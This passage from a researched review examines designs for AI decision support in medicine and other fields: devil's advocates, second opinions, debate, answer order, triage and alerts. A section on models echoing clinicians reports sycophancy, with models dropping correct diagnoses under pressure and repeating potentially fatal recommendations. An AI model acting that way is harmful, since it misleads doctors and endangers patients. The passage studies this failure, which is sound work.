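Only the devil's advocate that argued against the AI's advice throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. With four versions of the devil's advocate and several outcomes tested, a result so close to the 0.05 threshold could easily be luck. The versions that argued against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the model's arguments were too weak to persuade people who already agreed with each other.

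The experiment also favored an objector, because the advice was right about only 56% of the defendants on average, which left nearly as many wrong predictions to reject as right ones to keep. Even so, no version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong advice. The researchers had trained the advice model on data that left out Black defendants with few prior crimes, and its predictions for them were right only 37.5% of the time. The gain in accuracy came mainly from the other defendants. The devil's advocate had access to the model's predictions but not to information about its training, so it had no particular basis for objecting more strongly where the model was least accurate.

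Members of the groups with the best results rated their own performance lowest. They also rated the information from their teammates as less useful than people without a devil's advocate did (3.8 against 4.4 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort even as it improved the decisions. Some groups stopped listening to the AI when it repeated itself or kept asking about facts that weren't in the case file.

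People with little power in a group may value an AI that raises objections more than others do. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group with unequal power said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another junior member thought the effort was wasted if the group was going to reach the same decision anyway. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) added a version in which the junior member could send arguments privately to the AI, which rephrased them as its own. This hid who had dissented, but it often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied. Arguments the AI generated by itself improved the atmosphere.

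A designer can reduce the annoyance by having the AI object only when the group seems to need it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built an AI that did this, summarized the discussion and encouraged quiet members to contribute. Each of 138 three-person groups had to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member held some facts that the others lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. After new messages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each kind of intervention from 0 to 100 for how much it would help, and the AI stepped in only if a score exceeded 70. The score for an objection rose when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives. The AI could not see the candidates' ratings, so it did not know the right answer.

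Without the AI, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%). With it, they did so in 52 of 92 (57%), and the rate was the same whether the AI wrote to each member privately or to the whole group. This effect is much larger than in the reoffending experiment, but it is unclear how much of it came from the objections, because most participants also received summaries and some received encouragement. Groups with the AI were also far more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Since a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, part of the gain may have come from helping people agree. Objections alone would be unlikely to do that, which suggests that the summaries mattered.

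Whether a challenger helps individual managers is still an open question. In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a recommender with a challenger on complex managerial decisions. They predict that the challenger will improve decisions by making managers think through more of the information, but that it will also require more mental work. Evidence on workload is mixed. In the news-sorting experiment by Ma and colleagues, people found the devil's advocate more demanding than the analyzer, while the groups predicting reoffending reported much the same workload with or without a devil's advocate.

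### Explanations turned into questions

An AI can challenge someone by asking a question, without taking the opposite side. Suppose it has found that a recent operation could explain the sepsis patient's white cell count. It can tell the doctor this, or it can ask her, "Could the operation explain the white cell count?" The question gives her the same information but leaves her to draw the conclusion herself.

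*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared questions with explanations in an experiment where 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People who received questions were significantly better at recognizing flawed statements than people who received explanations or no help. The system giving the explanations was always correct, so anyone who believed them would have done very well. Evidently many people did not believe them, and they may have resisted questions less than verdicts on a political subject.

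Because the AI was always correct, the experiment cannot show whether questions protect people from a mistaken AI. A question based on a wrong analysis can still mislead someone, and wording such as "Does this really follow?" hints at the answer. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guidance page that draws on the experiment, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

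Experts may also find the questions too obvious. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, added questions to a copy of a system that predicts how well treatments for chronic low back pain will work. One question was whether the patient's age, 47, was relevant, since it was close to a warning threshold of 50. Another was, "Does the prediction change your initial judgement? If so, why?" Six spine specialists who already used the original system generally thought the questions would not help them reflect, because the questions covered factors that they always considered or that mattered little.

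The specialists did think questions could serve as reminders at the end of a long day and help novices learn what the system leaves out. For example, the model lowers its prediction for surgery if the patient has had a previous operation, but a specialist might disregard one from 20 years ago. A question about the date would show a novice this weakness. The specialists wanted questions that went beyond their routine, that they could answer and act on, and that came at the right moment. Fischer and colleagues have since used a language model to write the questions, but a few were about measurements, such as hemoglobin, that were not in the patient data.

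### Second opinions

An answer from another person or model can challenge an AI's recommendation without any argument. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments on how such second opinions affect people who already have advice from an AI. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, and the AI was right about 15 of them.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants saw the judgment of another person who had worked without the AI. Over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, whether this peer usually agreed or disagreed with the AI. With peers who mostly agreed, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. At those rates, over 100 reviews with the same AI, people would avoid about 3 errors on the 25 wrong predictions but make 4 to 5 new ones on the 75 correct predictions. A second opinion would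 improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. The measured differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

People did not rely on the AI more when the peer agreed with it. When the AI was wrong and the peer made the same mistake, people relied on the AI less than those who saw no second opinion. Seeing a second opinion seems to have made them more skeptical of the AI in general, in addition to whatever they learned from the opinion's content.

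In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who had only the first AI's opinion.

The third experiment tested showing a second opinion only when participants pressed a button for it, since people may have some sense of when the AI is wrong. Under-reliance still rose significantly among those who had the button, and over-reliance did not fall significantly. Only 34 to 39% of them ever pressed it, so the offer alone may have made some people doubt the AI.

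A further analysis of people who pressed the button is more encouraging, but it rests on very few participants. Among the 31 people who asked at least once and had peers who mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the button, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73% against 69%, a difference that chance could explain. People who asked and had peers who mostly disagreed with the AI became more likely to reject good advice. Asking at will may therefore help when the second advisor is good, but the experiment as a whole doesn't show that it solves the problem.

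### Debate and consultancy

A second opinion gives a doctor two answers and leaves her to choose. In a *debate*, two AIs argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge decides which one is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could not work out the answer herself could still recognize the better case.

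Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single AI, the consultant, that argues for an assigned answer. The answer is assigned at random, so the consultant argues for a wrong one half the time. The judge knows the consultant may be misleading her, but no opposing AI points out what it leaves out.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports an early result with human judges, who answered questions about stories they could not read, apart from quoted passages. In the main comparison, the debaters and consultants were people who had the full text. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. About half of the errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant hid the relevant evidence, a problem that should get worse with more skillful consultants.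 Many of the errors in debate came from mistakes by the honest debater, which greater skill should reduce. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy.

Stronger AI debaters soon did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar reading task. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after AI debates, compared with 60% without help.

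In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 because, unlike stories, the topic is political and people often already have firm beliefs about it. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate between two AIs than with consultancy from one. People with mainstream views benefited more than those who were skeptical of public health advice, but skeptics improved too.

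Consultancy is an easy standard to beat, though, because the AI argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The practical alternative is an ordinary recommender that is usually right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia et al., 2025) came closer to that comparison by having people check answers from an AI that they knew to be correct most of the time. Showing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. An AI that is usually right leaves few errors to catch, and a well-argued alternative can make people doubt its correct answers.

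Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier experiments that had produced more optimistic results. They found that the human judges had probably succeeded partly because they had information that the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

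## Whether the AI or the person answers first

A devil's advocate can't object until the doctor has named a diagnosis, so the doctor always answers first. A recommender or an analyzer can go before or after the doctor. The AI gives a *first opinion* if the doctor sees its answer before giving her own, and a *second opinion* if she answers first and can then change her mind.

If the screen shows "sepsis" before the doctor has made her own assessment, she may anchor on it and look mainly for findings that fit. She may also never find out what she would have concluded on her own, or that she would have been unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people said they didn't know 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Financial incentives raised the rate among people who saw the advice to only 7%.

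If the doctor answers "dehydration" first, she has committed herself to that diagnosis and may defend it. Reconsidering a case she regards as finished also takes effort. If a language model receives her answer along with the case, it may repeat her diagnosis as if it were an independent conclusion.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the AI answer first with having the physician answer first, using 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour to work on up to six written cases, and together they finished 254. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

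The researchers customized a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 by rewriting its instructions so that it would analyze the case by itself, then compare its analysis with the physician's, pointing out agreements and disagreements and commenting on each diagnosis. In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians read the AI's analysis before answering. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, such as Google or a medical reference site, and then gave the AI the case and their answers. After reading its response, they kept or revised their answers.

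Physicians scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources alone.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| AI first v. conventional resources | 9.9 (4.7 to 15.0) |
| AI second v. conventional resources | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first v. AI second, whole score | 3.0 (−1.7 to 7.6) |
| AI first v. AI second, final diagnosis and next steps only | 8.9 (1.1 to 16) |

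The two orders did not differ significantly overall, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly. That result is less certain than its interval suggests, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the test treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four.

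The groups differed in more than order. Physicians in the second-opinion group saw the comparison of the two analyses immediately, while it was optional for those in the first-opinion group. In 10% of the second-opinion cases, the AI left out the comparison.

The 75% is the score of the second-opinion group's own first answers, not that of a separate group of physicians. The gain from 75% to 82% therefore includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case again without AI. They also knew they could revise their answers, so they may have put less effort into their first attempt, which would exaggerate the benefit of both orders. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much these effects matter. They probably don't explain most of the gain, because physicians using conventional resources had a median score of 74% on the same cases in an earlier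 trial of an unmodified chatbot.

Recording a physician's answer before showing the AI's lets a hospital see when the AI does harm. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores in the second-opinion group rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. Most of the drops were one point out of four, while eight cases rose from zero to full marks. Nobody can calculate the same figures for the first-opinion group, because those physicians never recorded an answer without the AI. Their average score was higher, but the AI could have made their answers worse more often or less often than in the second-opinion group.

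GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the physicians took part in December 2024 and January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what doctors could achieve with current models. The AI alone averaged 87%, slightly but not significantly above both groups. (The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median.) With a stronger model, the order that makes physicians follow the AI more closely would tend to produce the higher average score, even if it made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

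### When the AI echoes the doctor

The customized GPT-4 had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues suspected from the transcripts that it wasn't doing so, and checked a sample of 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its "independent" analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not received them, its analysis contained all three of a matched physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gap for diagnoses.

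An echo makes agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right with a probability of

(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%

If the AI copies her answer half of the time, the probability that she is right when they agree falls to 78%. If it always copies her, the probability is still 70%, the same as before she saw its answer, though she will probably feel more confident.

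Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how common the problem is in newer models. They ran eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analyzed each case first alone and then with notes from a simulated clinician. The clinician was either an expert whose list of diagnoses included the correct one or a less capable colleague whose list did not. The model was still instructed to do its own analysis.

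With the expert's notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though they could do this just by copying the list. With the misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. Results varied widely between models, as the table shows for the misleading notes.

| Model | Change in how often it included the correct diagnosis (percentage points) |
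| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

Extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before it answers, made GPT-5 harder to mislead but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The misleading notes also included recommended next steps that could hurt the patient, some of which physicians had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

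A model that resists bad suggestions may also resist good ones. When a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o always gave up its wrong answer, but it also abandoned a right answer 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning abandoned right answers only about 6 to 7% of the time, but it accepted just 26 to 28% of valid corrections. A doctor therefore learns little about who is right when GPT-4o gives in or when GPT-5 doesn't.

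Lopez and colleagues recommend asking a compliant model for its analysis before telling it what the doctor thinks. Software could send the model the case alone, store its answer and reveal it only after the doctor has entered hers, so that neither influences the other's first judgment. The Everett trial did not test this arrangement, because participants in its second-opinion group gave the AI their answers together with the case.

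If the model has to see the doctor's reasoning, adding a statement that the doctor was not confident can help. Lopez and colleagues tried this on three models, and in all three it recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes while preserving the benefit of the expert's notes. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

These clinicians were simulated, and the newest models in the comparison date from late 2025. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) provides more recent evidence, using simulated patients. Models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations in which the patient disagreed without adding clinical facts. They adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% of the conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in 19.5%. Models might treat a doctor's opinion differently, but the switches to a third diagnosis show that pressure can also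 make a model's answer unstable without making it agree.

### When the doctor keeps her first answer

Older image-reading systems never received the radiologist's opinion, so they could not echo it. Researchers worried instead that people would anchor on the AI or ignore it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers.

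| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgments that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings marked present when the AI had flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clear-cut findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Median seconds per image | 152 | 139 |
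| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. When the AI answered first, radiologists agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy largely canceled out.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because only 7% of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been 93% accurate, which is better than either group. The difference in agreement with the AI is more informative, but it is small and comes from few people. It appeared mostly in findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged one of those, radiologists in the AI-first group marked it present 76% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. For critical findings the figures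 were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of what the AI showed.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice took no more time overall, but the process felt slower to them. They rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the group that saw the advice first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike stopping to reassess a diagnosis they have just completed. The researchers also found signs that the AI-first group took its disagreements with the AI more seriously. When radiologists in that group saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group.

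Physicians in the Everett trial reacted very differently from the radiologists to a second opinion. Of the physicians who answered first, 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work. GPT-4 gave them reasons and a chance to discuss the case, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence figure. The physicians had also volunteered for a study of AI, and many already used AI often.

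In another recent experiment, physicians who answered first were also willing to change their answers, but they often accepted bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used a language model. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time.

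Answering second does not always make a person defer to the AI. In breast cancer screening, two people often read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing the first reader with an AI. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked suspicious areas. After accounting for how accurate the first reading was, the odds that the final decision was correct were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI as when it was a radiologist.

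Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI had marked many more healthy areas and the radiologists did not reject all of them. Some of its mistakes were easy to recognize. Radiologists corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses. They may therefore have seemed skeptical of the AI partly because some of its errors were obvious, especially since they didn't know whether the first reader was an AI in half of the cases.

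### Making people think before they see advice

Asking the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice is one example of *cognitive forcing*, interrupting a quick, intuitive judgment to make the person think it through. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 lay people.

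Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then update their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. The results of these three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

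| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people reject bad advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people were right on about 72% of the remaining meals when they saw the advice at once and about 67% with cognitive forcing. The extra thinking apparently made them reject some good suggestions too.

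People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences weren't significant for the group as a whole. Across the designs, people tended to do best on the meals the AI got wrong when they used the systems they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chooses a design by asking doctors which they prefer could therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest AI errors.

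Buçinca and colleagues also looked at *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They split participants at the median and concluded that cognitive forcing mostly benefited those who scored high. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 2% when they saw the advice immediately. For low scorers, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant.

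However, the evidence for this inequality is mixed. When scored only on identifying the ingredient, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. High scorers also liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less, while low scorers' ratings hardly changed. People who dislike effortful thinking may therefore tolerate stricter designs better than designers expect, although picking ingredients for a few dollars is a poor test of what doctors would tolerate on every case.

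### Advice on request

A button that reveals the AI's advice lets a doctor form her own view undisturbed and see the AI's answer only when she wants it. This seems to avoid the worst problems of having either the AI or the doctor answer first, but it works only if she asks at the right moments. In the film-review experiment with second opinions on request, most people never pressed the button.

Doctors' use of such a system can also decline quickly. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine* that followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department for four weeks. Doctors in one unit could open SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models, but their use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72,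 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later.

Bad advice probably doesn't explain the decline, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible for the decline within a shift, though crowding or a different mix of patients later in the day could have the same effect. Fatigue explains the decline over the four weeks less well, unless the shifts became harder. Doctors may have lost interest once the system was no longer new, or concluded it wasn't worth the time. The average patient stayed 4.9 hours in both units, so the system did not visibly speed up the department.

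If fatigue is the cause, doctors are less likely to ask for advice when they may need it most. Showing the advice automatically would solve this problem but bring back the risk of anchoring. The doctors did seem to choose when to ask, since the odds that they would open SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Asking selectively helps with cases a doctor already finds difficult, but not when the doctor is sure of a wrong diagnosis and sees no reason to ask.

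## Sorting the cases, or speaking only when something looks wrong

A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis can still get help from an AI that checks the case without being asked. The AI may sort cases so that some get more human attention than others, or it may run in the background and interrupt only when it finds a likely problem. Both roles affect where people look before they have any advice to weigh.

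A busy doctor may take a low ranking or the absence of an alert as reassurance and look at the case less carefully. If the AI has missed something, the mistake is harder to catch than a bad recommendation, because nothing appears on the screen for her to disagree with.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on sorting comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

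| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in detection was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due, were 12% less common with AI. That difference was not significant, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main goal was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, which it did.

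*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, found that AI cut the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. At 50 mammograms an hour, this would save one radiologist about 4.6 months of work.

The percentages make the rise in detection look more clearly beneficial than it is. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without it (338 against 262), but that only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterward (82 against 93). The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the additional cancers found with AI would probably have turned up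 at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raised this concern about in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. By the interim analysis, radiologists had found 60 of these with AI and 38 without it.

The trial also cannot show how much of the improvement came from sorting, because the AI group differed from the other group in several ways. Its radiologists saw every mammogram's risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they also saw marks on suspicious areas, after first looking at the mammogram without them. And they had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

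Sorting alone probably does not explain the additional cancers found. It removed the second reader from 92% of mammograms, and second readers usually increase detection. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite estimated that a second reader adds 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women. Sorting explains the saved work, but the marks, the visible scores or the recall instruction are more likely causes of the higher detection. Separating these effects would require a trial in which one group had sorting without marks and another had marks without sorting.

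*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, which suggests that an AI can help by choosing cases for a second look without influencing the first. However, the radiologists still have to do just as many readings.

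### When almost every case is normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Sorting the cases makes that share even higher for part of the work. The table shows where radiologists in the AI group had found cancers by the interim analysis.

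| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Twelve of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. If one of them read only low-risk mammograms, she would find about one cancer a year.

People who rarely see a problem tend to demand more evidence before they report one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* examined this with 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. When radiologists read the same mammograms as a set, they caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Their criterion (c) was about −0.2, compared with +0.9 in ordinary screening.

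A change of threshold is only part of the explanation, because d′ also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3. The radiologists may have been readier to say yes because no patient's care depended on their answers in the study. With support from an AI calibrated to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, they caught 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. The AI seems to have moved them back toward the stricter threshold (c rose to about +0.2), though d′ also improved.

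Being stricter about recalls makes sense where cancer is rare. Lång and colleagues deliberately relied on this effect, expecting low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and high scores to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer.

The plan works only when the score is right. If a cancer gets a low score, the woman loses her second reader, and the remaining reader has a reason to expect no cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study, 135 of 1,254 cancers had scores of 1 to 7 out of 10. Of these, 109 were interval cancers, which the original screening had not detected. Radiologists had found the other 26 at screening, and a program that skipped low-scoring mammograms would have missed them. Those 26 were 2.7% of all screen-detected cancers.

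### Letting the model decide some cases

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. In an approach called *learning to defer*, a model decides some cases by itself and hands the rest to a person. The computer scientists David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the approach under that name in 2018.

The simplest rule is to hand over every case on which the model is unsure. Learning to defer also considers how well the person is likely to do. If a mistake costs 1 unit and the person's time costs k, the model should hand over a case when

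chance that the model is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + k

Suppose k is 0.02, so that reading 50 scans counts as much as one mistake. On a blurred scan, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the doctor 30%. The model should keep the case because the doctor is more likely to be wrong. On a clear scan that shows an unusual implant, the model has an 8% chance of being wrong and the doctor 1%, so the doctor should read it. A rule that handed over only cases with more than a 10% chance of model error would assign both scans to the wrong reader.

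Developers estimate these chances from past cases for which they have the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. But those people were working through the usual mix of cases. Once the model takes the easy ones, the mix changes, and the radiologists' results on the set in which half the cases were cancer suggest that people's errors may change too. A hospital would need to measure its doctors' errors again after the model starts deferring cases to them.

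Deferral also does not protect against errors the model makes confidently. If the model misjudges an unfamiliar kind of case and estimates a low chance of error, no person sees the case. Lång and colleagues considered letting AI read low-scoring mammograms alone, but chose to have a radiologist read every one.

### Why people stop responding to alerts

An AI that monitors in the background has the same problem with rare conditions, because the value of an alert depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for 90% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who don't.

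| Patients with sepsis, out of 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A nurse on the second ward who learns that 11 out of 12 alerts are false may begin to dismiss them without looking. This is called *alarm fatigue*. The habit is hard to break because dismissing an alert is usually the right choice. The hospital can raise the threshold for alerts, but the system will then miss more patients with sepsis. The hospital can also vary how forcefully alerts interrupt, so that only the most serious ones stop the nurse's work.

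### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told NPR that she would otherwise have sent him home (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

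The box came from AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that the clinic network Penda Health runs inside its electronic records. An early version gave feedback only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The second version checks the record automatically each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes this version's three signals.

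| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green checkmark | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concern | Open the message if she wants to |
| Red pop-up | Concern about safety | Acknowledge the message, then change the plan or keep it |

Penda made many changes after watching clinicians use the system. In early tests, the system checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Gaps in the patient's history set off so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the standard, though missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Penda also added the green checkmark because clinicians had been pausing in case a warning was coming.

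In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. The software ran invisibly for the others, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. At first, the alerts made little difference, and 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

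Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much less common each type of error was among the clinicians who had it.

| Type of error | First month | After active coaching began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

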